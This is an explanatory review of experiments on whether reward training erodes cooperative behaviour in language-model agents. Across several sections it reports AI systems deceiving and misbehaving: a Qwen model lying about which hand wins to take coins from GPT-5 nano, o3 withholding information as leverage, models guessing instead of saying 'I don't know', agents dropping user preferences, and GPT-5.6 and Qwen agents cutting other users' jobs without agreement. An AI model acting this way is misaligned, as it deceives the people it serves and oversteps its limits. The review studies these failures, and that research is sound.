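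Geng and colleagues started their simulated agents with estimates that favoured refusing to help. With $\gamma=0.999$, the agents still learned to cooperate under individual reward in the repeated, reputation and environmental games, helped by chance fluctuations in their training data. However, they only had to choose between helping and refusing, and they stored their estimates in a simple table. An agent in Cleanup has to learn to find the river and clean it before it can discover any benefit, so cooperation may be very hard to reach even if it would be stable once reached.

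These results are compatible with Leibo and colleagues' finding that more patient agents cooperate less. Patience only makes an agent respond more to delayed consequences, so it supports cooperation only where those consequences favour it. In the environmental game, refusing to help harms the agent later, whereas in Gathering, attacking a rival benefits it later.

### What agents without habits can't show

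The Cleanup agents had no cooperative habits when training began, so when they failed under individual reward, they had not learned to cooperate rather than lost the ability. Where a guilt term, team reward or a repeated game led agents to cooperate, the behaviour was new to them. None of these experiments measures whether a model that starts out cooperative keeps its habits when its reward ignores them.

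Agents may learn to cooperate and then stop within a single run. Hughes and colleagues suggest that cleaning is among the first things agents learn in Cleanup, since nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Agents rewarded individually may then stop cleaning as they discover that they can leave the work to others. They would be losing a habit that the same reward had produced shortly before, rather than one they started with.

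Piche and colleagues make the same distinction between small networks that start uninformed and language models, which bring human-like social norms from earlier training. How agents start can affect what they end up learning. Geng and colleagues show this in a one-round game where two identical agents each choose whether to help, and refusing always earns more reward. If both start with high enough estimates of their rewards and rarely try a random action, they can settle into helping most of the time. When helping adds 2 to the other agent's reward and takes 1 from the helper's, they must act randomly less than about 29% of the time for this to happen. The cooperation lasts only because the agents explore too little, and it collapses when they explore more. A language model that almost always helps at first might likewise keep helping for a while under individual reward because it seldom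 tries anything else.

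## Language models measured before and after reward training

Unlike the networks in simulated worlds, language models already have cooperative habits when reward training begins, so experimenters can check whether those habits last. In studies that compared models before and after this training, several kinds of cooperative or considerate behaviour declined, most of which had been lowering the models' reward. The main exception is an experiment in which agents stopped following users' preferences, including one they could have followed with almost no loss of reward.

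### Games in which cooperation lowers the reward

Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each play ten-round games against copies of itself. The first game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperating players earn 3 points each and two defecting players earn 1 each. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The prompt labelled the moves A and B and did not name the game, to keep the models from relying on descriptions of it in their pretraining data.

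In the second game, players divide hats, books and balls, and each can see how much the other values them. Both state how many of each item they want. If together they ask for more of an item than there are, each receives a share in proportion to its request. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books, and one player values each book at 10 and each hat at 1, while the other's values are the reverse. If each asks only for the items it values more, both earn 100. If only the first player asks for everything, it earns 105 and the other earns 50. If both ask for everything, both earn 55.

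The third game adds communication. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. Each player sends one message before requesting coins. They can work out who should have the coins only if they tell each other their hands.

Under individual reward, every model ended up earning what greedy players earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above that level and drifted down to it, a clear loss of cooperation. In the other two games, only the Qwen models ever earned more than greedy players, and only briefly. The Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play, so they either had little cooperation to lose or did not yet play well enough to show any.

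The individual reward, rather than further training itself, seems to be responsible, because the same algorithm produced full cooperation in the coin game when each player received the sum of both players' rewards. But cooperating in social dilemmas like these lowers a player's own reward, whereas writing a note normally doesn't lower agent A's reward.

One detail of the coin game is closer to A's note. The trained players kept telling each other their hands truthfully, and then both asked for all the coins. When both players do that, a truthful message cannot change how the coins are divided, so a player loses nothing by being honest.

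In another run of the same game, Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that did not learn during the run. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent, and the gap between their rewards widened. In some conversations it lied about which hand beats which and claimed the coins on that basis, and GPT-5 nano accepted. The researchers did only one run because querying GPT-5 nano was expensive. The few sample conversations are not enough to tell how often the model lied. A revised version of the paper reports that greedy agents can also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model.

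### Declines that begin before reward training

Developers usually train a model on example answers before they train it on rewards, and that earlier stage can reduce cooperation too. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three published versions of each of seven open models: the original one trained only to predict text, one trained on example answers, and a final one trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the models and four payoff settings.

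| Game | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a cost to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Restraint in using a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that pays if enough others join | 87% | 76% | 78% |

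Most of the decline happened during training on example answers, before any reward was used. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions could wrongly attribute the whole decline to the reward. The early drop may also overstate how much cooperation was lost, because in the first game the original models cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs were, as they would if they picked at random without understanding the game.

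The final stage reduced cooperation by a further 1 to 8 percentage points in the first four games, where a player can do better by leaving cooperation to others. It did not reduce cooperation in the last game, where each player benefits from joining if enough others join. This is consistent with the idea that training reduces cooperation mainly where cooperating leaves a player worse off. However, most of the final versions were trained on preferences between answers. Only DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, was trained on a task.

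Players cooperated less when Liu and colleagues showed them 40 past rounds instead of two. Cooperation fell by about 1 point in the original models, 8 points in the models trained on example answers and 11 points in the final versions. A test with short histories could therefore overstate how cooperative an agent will be on a long task.

### Admitting that a question has no answer

An agent that lacks the information for a job can help whoever assigned the job by saying so instead of guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this behaviour in single agents in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding a correct answer with 1 and anything else with 0. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

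The researchers tested each model before and after training on questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a key number missing. All four models replied "I don't know" less often after training, on all three sets of questions. On one set of word problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. These losses are real, but the models answered most of the unanswerable questions even before training.

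The reward explains the direction of the change. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always scored 0, while a guess occasionally scored 1. If one guess in twenty is right, guessing scores 0.05 more on average than admitting ignorance. What the models learned on these problems carried over to unanswerable questions. This can happen because the same weights handle both kinds of question, and it could happen to agent A too. If A can fix every bug it sees in training, it may learn never to report that a bug description is too vague to act on.

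Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. On the researchers' own test questions, three of the four models gave that reply 73% to 90% of the time. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, and never by more than 10.

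The mathematical training also made Qwen2.5-7B answer "I don't know" to 94% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after ordinary training. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were mathematical. The model could have become reluctant to answer factual questions of any kind.

### Solutions that are right but hard to check

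Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that rewarding a model for correct answers can also make its explanations worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid.

The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's good solutions from its bad ones. As training went on, they became slower and less accurate. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The decline was largest on problems the model often got wrong, where a reader most needs to find the mistake. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the decline.

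Readability may have conflicted with the reward here, because solving a problem several ways could help the model reach the right answer but gives the reader more to read. When Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, the solutions stayed as readable as they were at the start, but the model was less accurate than the one trained only on correctness.

In this experiment, the model's working was also the text people had to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the two, so that the model can reason in whatever way helps and then write a clear explanation. Agent A's note is already separate from its work on the bug, so a reward for correct fixes puts less pressure on how A writes the note, but it also gives A no reason to write clearly.

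### Users' preferences that the task reward ignores

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* is the study closest to agent A's situation, because its agents worked for users with preferences that the task reward did not cover. The starting model was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters.

The agents learned two kinds of task. In the coding task, they had to find the functions in a program that needed changing, and their score depended on how well their list matched the correct one. In the research task, they had to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. Another language model had rewritten most of the requests to be vague, cutting the coding requests from an average of 194 words to 11. GPT-5 Nano played the user. It had the full request, could answer the agent's questions, and followed one of 20 preference profiles, such as taking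 one question at a time, answering only multiple-choice questions, or wanting no questions at all.

Besides task success, the researchers measured two things:

- **Proactivity** depends on how much effort the agent's questions demand. GPT-5 Nano classed a question as low-effort if the full request contained the answer, medium-effort if the user could only reply "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting the code. A session scores 1 if it is low-effort throughout and 0 otherwise. It also scores 0 if the agent gives a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything.
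- **Personalisation** is the share of sessions in which the agent followed the user's preference, counting only sessions in which it asked at least one question. Fixed rules checked six of the preferences, for example by counting questions, and GPT-5 Nano judged the others.

The researchers trained four versions of the model with different rewards. The table gives the average results for vague requests, out of 100.

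| Reward in training | Coding: task | Coding: proactivity | Coding: preferences | Research: task | Research: proactivity | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| Task and proactivity | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
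| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Training on task reward alone raised the coding score by 18.2 points but lowered proactivity by 1.3 and adherence to preferences by 11.6. On the research task, it raised the score by 7.3 and proactivity by 2.0 but lowered adherence to preferences by 16.6.

The final scores do not show a clear loss of proactivity, because the changes are small and go in opposite directions, but the study's training curves show a gradual decline. The measure may also hide a decline in the quality of questions. An agent that gets better at the task should score somewhat higher on proactivity, because a wrong answer without a question lowers the score. The coding agents became much better at the task, but their proactivity scores did not rise.

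Adherence to preferences clearly fell in both tasks. Part of the fall could be due to which sessions were counted, since training may have changed when the agents asked questions. But following the users' preferences was part of the job and the task reward did not measure it, just as A's tests don't check for a note that A's instructions require.

Overall, the agents don't seem to have had to sacrifice users' preferences to earn task reward. The version trained on all three rewards did about as well on both tasks as the version trained on the task alone. But the effect on task score depends on the preference. Obeying a user who wants no questions probably lowers the score, because the agent has to work from an eleven-word request. Ignoring the preference of a user who answers only multiple-choice questions also lowers it, because the agent learns nothing from the reply.

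A third kind of preference should hardly affect the task. One simulated user, who had not appeared in training, wanted every question wrapped in JSON, a standard format for structured data that adds only a few characters. The agent complied almost every time at first, but compliance fell to about 30% in a version trained without a preference reward. Across eight such unseen preferences, adherence rose at first, then began to fall after about 100 of the 200 training steps.

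The JSON result is the best evidence in these experiments that training can remove a considerate habit that takes almost no effort. Perhaps the agent learned from the preferences in its training that it could ignore preferences in general, including harmless ones. The training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in it preserved the habit. The study didn't test this explanation, and the result concerns only one preference.

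Rewarding one kind of considerate behaviour did not reliably preserve another. Adding a reward for proactivity made adherence to preferences fall further on the coding task (21.8 points instead of 11.6) but less on the research task. Adding a reward for preferences lowered proactivity on the coding task by 6.0 points from its starting level. Rewarding agent A's notes therefore may not keep A willing to answer B's questions.

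The added rewards were small. An agent earned 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort and another 0.05 for following the user's preference. It lost 0.1 for each medium-effort question, 0.5 for each high-effort one, and varying amounts for ignoring preferences. The algorithm limited the total reward to between 0 and 1, so a perfect solution gained nothing from the bonuses. The added rewards still raised coding proactivity from 43.7 to 75.6 and adherence to preferences from 69.1 to 89.3, which is consistent with GRPO's ability to amplify small differences in reward.

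In a preliminary comparison, agents with neither the bonus nor the penalties asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 2.39 were good. With both, they asked 1.10 questions, of which 1.02 were good. The rewards greatly increased the share of questions that were good but reduced the number of good questions.

The researchers also had 33 people with programming experience work with three models on coding problems, in 300 sessions. Participants gave the version trained on all three rewards an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The trained version solved 71% of the problems and the starting model 70%, so its higher rating probably came from how it interacted. Some participants still complained of generic or excessive questions. No participant used the version trained on the task reward alone, so the evidence that task reward made the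 agents less considerate comes entirely from simulated users and automatic checks.

### Making more or fewer demands on the user

Agents can also learn to get reward at the user's expense. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to uncover hidden information, such as the twist in a story. At each turn, the agent could investigate further or submit an answer to a simulated user and get feedback. Some versions lost reward for turning to the user twice in a row or for thinking so long that they reached their length limit.

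| Share of actions that involved the user (models with 4 billion parameters) | With the penalties | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Function task | 21% | 38% |
| Telepathy task | 19% | 53% |
| Turtle task (story twists) | 29% | 87% |

Both versions had the same preparatory training, so the difference in reward probably caused the extra demands. Yao and colleagues did not report results for the untrained models of this size, so the comparison can't show whether task reward made the agents more demanding than they were at the start. The extra demands brought little benefit, as the version without penalties had a higher final score only on the function task (0.72 against 0.69).

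Training can also make an agent less demanding without rewarding it for that. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose search questions that lead to more of the evidence a task requires. This training involved no customers. The researchers then used the model in a customer-service agent for a simulated shop.

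In one case, a customer wanted to change the size of a pair of boots but had forgotten the order number. The original model, guided only by a prompt, asked for the email address and order number sixteen times. The trained model used the customer's name and ZIP code to look up the account, then found the order through it. Overall, training more than doubled the success rate on retail tasks, and the agent asked fewer questions.

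This is a gain in considerate behaviour that the training did not score, plausibly because finding information independently helps with the trained task and saves the customer trouble. The training used comparisons between questions, not reinforcement learning, but reward could produce the same kind of benefit. For instance, if agent A gets better at tracing how functions depend on one another, its notes may become more useful to agent B.

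Some models have little unrewarded cooperative behaviour to lose. In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) showed 22 models pictures that they could not identify without help, such as an object hidden behind blocks. The models rarely asked the user to move the blocks or improve the picture, and larger models weren't consistently better at this. After reinforcement learning with a reward designed to encourage such requests, a model made them even in unfamiliar situations.

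### Abilities that survive reinforcement learning

There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves much of what a model could already do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some copies learned from example answers. Others learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, programming and following instructions.

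The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance. Those trained on example answers reached similar results on the new task only by losing much of their earlier performance. Across both methods, the amount lost was closely related to how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

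Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, whereas training on example answers can shift it towards text it would almost never have written. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to find a policy close to the original model among those that solve a task equally well. The source of the text seems to matter more than the training method, because a small model trained on examples specially chosen to be close to its original behaviour forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

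This tendency is a reason to expect agent A to keep writing a note that doesn't affect its reward. Policies with and without the note solve the task equally well, and the one with the note is closer to the starting model. The tendency would not preserve honest "I don't know" replies or cooperation in a social dilemma, because a policy that keeps them gets less reward.

But the benchmarks mostly test whether a model *can* do something when asked. Agent A could stop writing notes even if it could still write excellent ones. Similarly, an agent could understand other agents without helping them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made agents better at working out other players' hidden roles and predicting their decisions. Agents could use these skills to give their teammates more useful help or to exploit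 them more effectively.

### How far cost explains the losses

Most of these losses occurred because the behaviour conflicted with the reward. The game players earned more reward by taking more for themselves, and the mathematics models earned more by guessing. Where there was little or no conflict, behaviour mostly persisted. The players in the coin game stayed honest, models kept joining projects that benefited everyone, and reinforcement learning left unrelated abilities almost intact.

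The fall in adherence to users' preferences is harder to explain. Some of it probably comes from preferences that made the task harder, but the JSON format did not. Its few extra characters might still have reduced the reward if they sometimes caused errors or pushed the agent over a limit, and GRPO can train strongly against a behaviour that reduces the reward only slightly. The fall could also be due to chance, since the published scores don't show how much separate training runs varied. Or the agent may have learned to disregard preferences in general because ignoring some of them increased its reward.

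These explanations call for different remedies. If small losses in reward are the cause, the developer can exempt agent A's notes from the length limit. That will not help if A has learned to disregard requests that nobody checks, because A would still learn this from the rest of its training. The developer would then have to check whether A follows such requests at least some of the time, as Shi and colleagues did when they made one problem in ten unanswerable.

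The researchers could fairly easily collect the data to separate these explanations. They could divide the 20 preferences into those that hinder the task, help with it or make no difference, and track each group through several training runs on task reward alone. If only the preferences that hinder the task decline, the conflict with the reward is enough to explain the loss. If the neutral preferences also decline consistently across runs, an agent can lose a considerate habit simply because the habit doesn't affect its reward, and notes that don't hinder agent A's task would also be at risk.

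## Tests of whether finished models help when helping earns nothing

Some finished models withhold help even when their instructions ask for it and giving it would have no downside for them, while others share almost everything. Groups also fail because agents forget to ask for what they need, miss a message or leave their own work unfinished, so a low group score doesn't always mean that the agents refused to help.

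### A hundred pieces of information

Yadav and colleagues' ten-agent game is the closest of these tests to agent A's situation. At the start, 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, are divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can take any number of actions to request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy.

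Each submitted task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it. Because the instructions in the prompt are to maximize the whole system's revenue, an agent that ignores a request disobeys them for no gain. This is like agent A leaving out a note that its instructions require but its tests don't check.

Yadav and colleagues also wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. Ten copies of it completed 204 tasks on average, which serves as the ceiling. Eight language models then played five times each, with a single model controlling all ten agents in each run. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79% of the ceiling.

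The paper's data show no clear relationship in either direction between capability and cooperation, although its title raises the question of whether more capable models are less cooperative. Across the eight models, the correlation between group output and general ability, measured by a public ranking based on users' votes, was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. o3 did much worse than o3-mini (17% against 50%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also highly capable, did best.

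### Unwilling or unable

To find out why groups fell short, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, so the agents only have to answer and submit their tasks. If output is still low, the agents are probably not sending what others need. In the other version, the software truthfully answers every request, so the agents only have to ask and submit. Low output then suggests that the agents lack skill, since none of them can withhold anything.

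| Share of the ceiling reached | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly when nothing was automated, but for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well when the software made the requests, but it was poor at asking for what it needed. o3 was nearly perfect when it received whatever it asked for, so it understood the tasks, but its groups failed when agents had to rely on one another.

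The agents' private notes suggest that o3 withheld information deliberately. The prompt asked each agent to record its thoughts every round. The researchers searched these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market and nothing to bargain for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents tended to answer requests first. o3's notes fit its behaviour, though the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its decision.

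But withholding doesn't explain all of o3's poor result. When nothing was automated, o3 answered 60% of requests and submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all four pieces. When the software handled the replies, o3 submitted all such tasks. Automating the replies removed a chore as well as the opportunity to withhold, so o3 may have managed its own tasks better because it had less to do.

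### The odd result for o3-mini

When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received. But when the software took over the requests, its groups' performance fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling, which Yadav and colleagues interpret as a failure to cooperate.

Automated requests should have helped, because agents that shared as readily as before would receive their missing pieces at least as quickly, without having to ask. The detailed results show that o3-mini answered fewer requests in this version, 76.5%, but that drop is too small to explain the result. If each request has a 76.5% chance of an answer and the software repeats unanswered ones every round, the four pieces for a task would take about 1.9 rounds to arrive on average instead of one. A task would then take about three rounds instead of two, and output would fall to roughly two thirds of the ceiling.

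Some of the remaining shortfall came from unfinished work. When nothing was automated, o3-mini's agents submitted 95% of the tasks for which they had every piece, but they submitted only 61% when requests were automated. Similarly, GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests when they were automated (65% instead of 45%), but it submitted fewer of its ready tasks and its output halved, so refusal to help does not fully explain the shortfall. Perhaps the requests distracted the agents from their own tasks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost perfectly under the same arrangement.

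o3-mini's private notes contain hardly any sign of deliberate withholding. Only 0.1% included the phrases that were so common in o3's, even though the groups that wrote them completed just 27 tasks on average. The 95% figure is itself uncertain, because another table in the paper gives o3-mini's response rate as 70.5% for runs with exactly the same average output. The evidence that o3 withheld information is therefore fairly good, while o3-mini may have been willing but disorganised.

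### A bonus, a protocol and hidden results

Yadav and colleagues tested three remedies. The first paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information it truthfully shared. The second added a short protocol to the prompt that told agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit as soon as they can. The third hid the other agents' revenue. The table gives the average number of tasks completed, out of a possible 204.

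| Model | No remedy | Sharing bonus | Protocol | Others' results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 100 | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 137 | 157 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 137 | 166 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 123 | 129 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 126 | 140 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 163 | 165 | 162 |

The bonus almost tripled o3's output, but greater willingness to share seems to explain only part of the gain. With the bonus, o3 answered 69% of requests, up from 60%, and submitted 77% of its ready tasks, up from 45%, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting. Agents that no longer had a reason to bargain may have had more attention left for finishing their work.

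For GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the protocol worked better than the bonus. Yadav and colleagues regard the protocol mainly as a remedy for lack of skill, but it also explicitly tells agents to send what others request, so it could equally have helped by making clear that they should share. A specific instruction helped these models more than a general instruction to cooperate. If the same is true of agent A, asking it to list anything that will break when someone extends the code should work better than asking it to be a good colleague.

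Most of the weaker groups did better when the experimenters hid the other agents' results, public system notices and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. Seeing one another's results might have made the agents competitive, but the improvement could also have come from a shorter or less distracting prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse without this information, though its runs varied so much that the drop may be due to chance.

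### Games in which cooperating costs something

Unlike sending information, cooperating in a public-goods game leaves the player worse off. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. They can keep their tokens or put them into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. If all seven agents share one pool, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token, but the group gains 0.6. Each round, agents also choose whether to join a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another.

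The researchers compared reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with conventional ones. The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never gave 5 or fewer. Of the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 on average and gave 5 or fewer in 51%.

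The prompt gave the agents no goal, so when o1-mini explained a contribution of zero by writing that this would maximise its own payoff, it had supplied that aim itself. The test therefore gives evidence about a model's default behaviour, which is also what matters when nobody has told agent A whether to leave a note.

The researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. The increase is uncertain because the highest setting had only one run, in which 30% of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. But this comparison at least holds the model constant, and it does not support the claim that more reasoning makes models contribute less.

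Li and Shirado (2025) tested models in six economic games and also found reasoning models less cooperative (*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*). Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds.

This gap has largely disappeared in newer models, which defect whether or not they reason. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. When the players met only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with reasoning on or off) and a small Qwen model nearly always chose the selfish action. Only GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public-goods game.

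But *CoopEval* prompted each model to maximise its own points. In a one-off dilemma, a model that follows this instruction has to defect, so the result mostly shows that recent models follow it more consistently than GPT-4o does. It is little evidence of how they would treat a colleague when told to help or given no instruction either way.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that cooperating could serve a player's own interest. The scores below are averaged over all pairings of the six models, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

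| Rule added to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a detailed record of their past and their partners' past | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their own past only | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it, by a published plan | 0.70 |
| Contracts that transfer points depending on what each player does | 0.80 |

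Results differed greatly between these rules, although in theory cooperation can be stable under each of them. Reputation did worst. Players cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, and showing players more of the record made the results slightly worse. A shared record of which agents leave good notes might therefore achieve less than theory suggests.

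Models instructed to be selfish can still cooperate when the rules make it worthwhile, and most of the models' written justifications referred to their own gain. Self-interest gives A no reason to write a note that brings it nothing.

### Facts that only one agent knows

In most of these tests, an agent either answers a request or chooses between options set by the experimenters. But agent B can't ask for a warning about a fault it has never heard of, so agent A has to realise that B doesn't know about the fault and volunteer the warning.

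An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) comes closer to this. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has facts of its own, which together show that the other option is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups of people often choose wrongly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

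Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups could have solved the problem by pooling what they knew.

A group can fail even when every agent shares what it knows. An agent may mention its fact once and drop it when the others disagree, or the others may give the fact too little weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports evidence for the second problem. Teams of language models performed worse than their best-informed member, even when told who that member was, with performance losses of up to 41% on machine-learning benchmarks. Teams tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions, and larger teams did so more. Some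 of Anthropic's groups may therefore have heard the decisive facts and still voted for the wrong option.

Mythos 5's much higher score suggests that a stronger model can be better at unprompted sharing, or at recognising its importance. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini suggests the opposite, but it tested whether models send information on request, which takes little intelligence. Sharing unprompted requires a model to spot that a fact is decisive and unknown to everyone else, which takes a good deal more. A model could become better at spotting such facts while growing less willing to send information on request.

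### A separate agent for each user

Agents that share a codebase often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) studies this situation by comparing a single agent that acts for all the users (a coordinator) with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The agents in the team can message one another but are given no common goal.

The experiments used four settings. In one, researchers share a limited overnight budget for running jobs. In another, programmers want their fixes merged before a deadline, but only some of the fixes can be tested in time. A third is a fully booked clinic that has to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it instead shows how often the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient was rebooked.

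| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange a joint food order, restaurant booking or trip. One user has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did.

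Much of the evidence suggests that the failures did not come from agents selfishly looking after their own users. In the clinic, the urgent patient's own agent frequently failed to get the patient a same-day appointment. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list or advice instead, and Opus 5's agents often booked a later day. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, the agent handling the booking had all the relevant facts. Stricter instructions about same-day bookings, combined with advice to act on information from other callers, raised Opus 5's success rate to 95% and Sonnet 5's to 92%. Both rates were higher than the models' coordinators had achieved without those instructions.

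For the assistants, the main problem was that messages went unread. The agent that placed the order or made the booking had almost always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases the message was not yet in the text it was working from. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed team runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the runs repeated with the rule, compared with 46% of those repeated without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

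Agents failed in a different way when they shared a budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. No agent had been responsible for the whole budget, and putting an extra agent in charge of the others improved results at every team size.

Some agents were also plainly uncooperative. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because it freed money for more valuable jobs. Group output is therefore an unreliable measure of how agents treat one another. A team can also score badly even when every agent means to help.

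These results also reflect real conflicts between users. Giving way on a shared budget leaves the agent's own user worse off, whereas writing a note barely affects A's user. The unread messages are more relevant to A. A good note does not help B if B starts work without opening it, and a developer who looked only at B's results could wrongly conclude that A had stopped writing notes.

### Models released in late 2026

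The newest models vary as much as the older ones did. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) scored 18 models on 240 tasks, each with the same language-model partners. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 76.6, and its score rose to 82.2 at high reasoning effort. As with o3-mini's contributions, more reasoning went with better teamwork within the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The scores reflect both skill and willingness to help, so a higher score does not show that a model is more willing.

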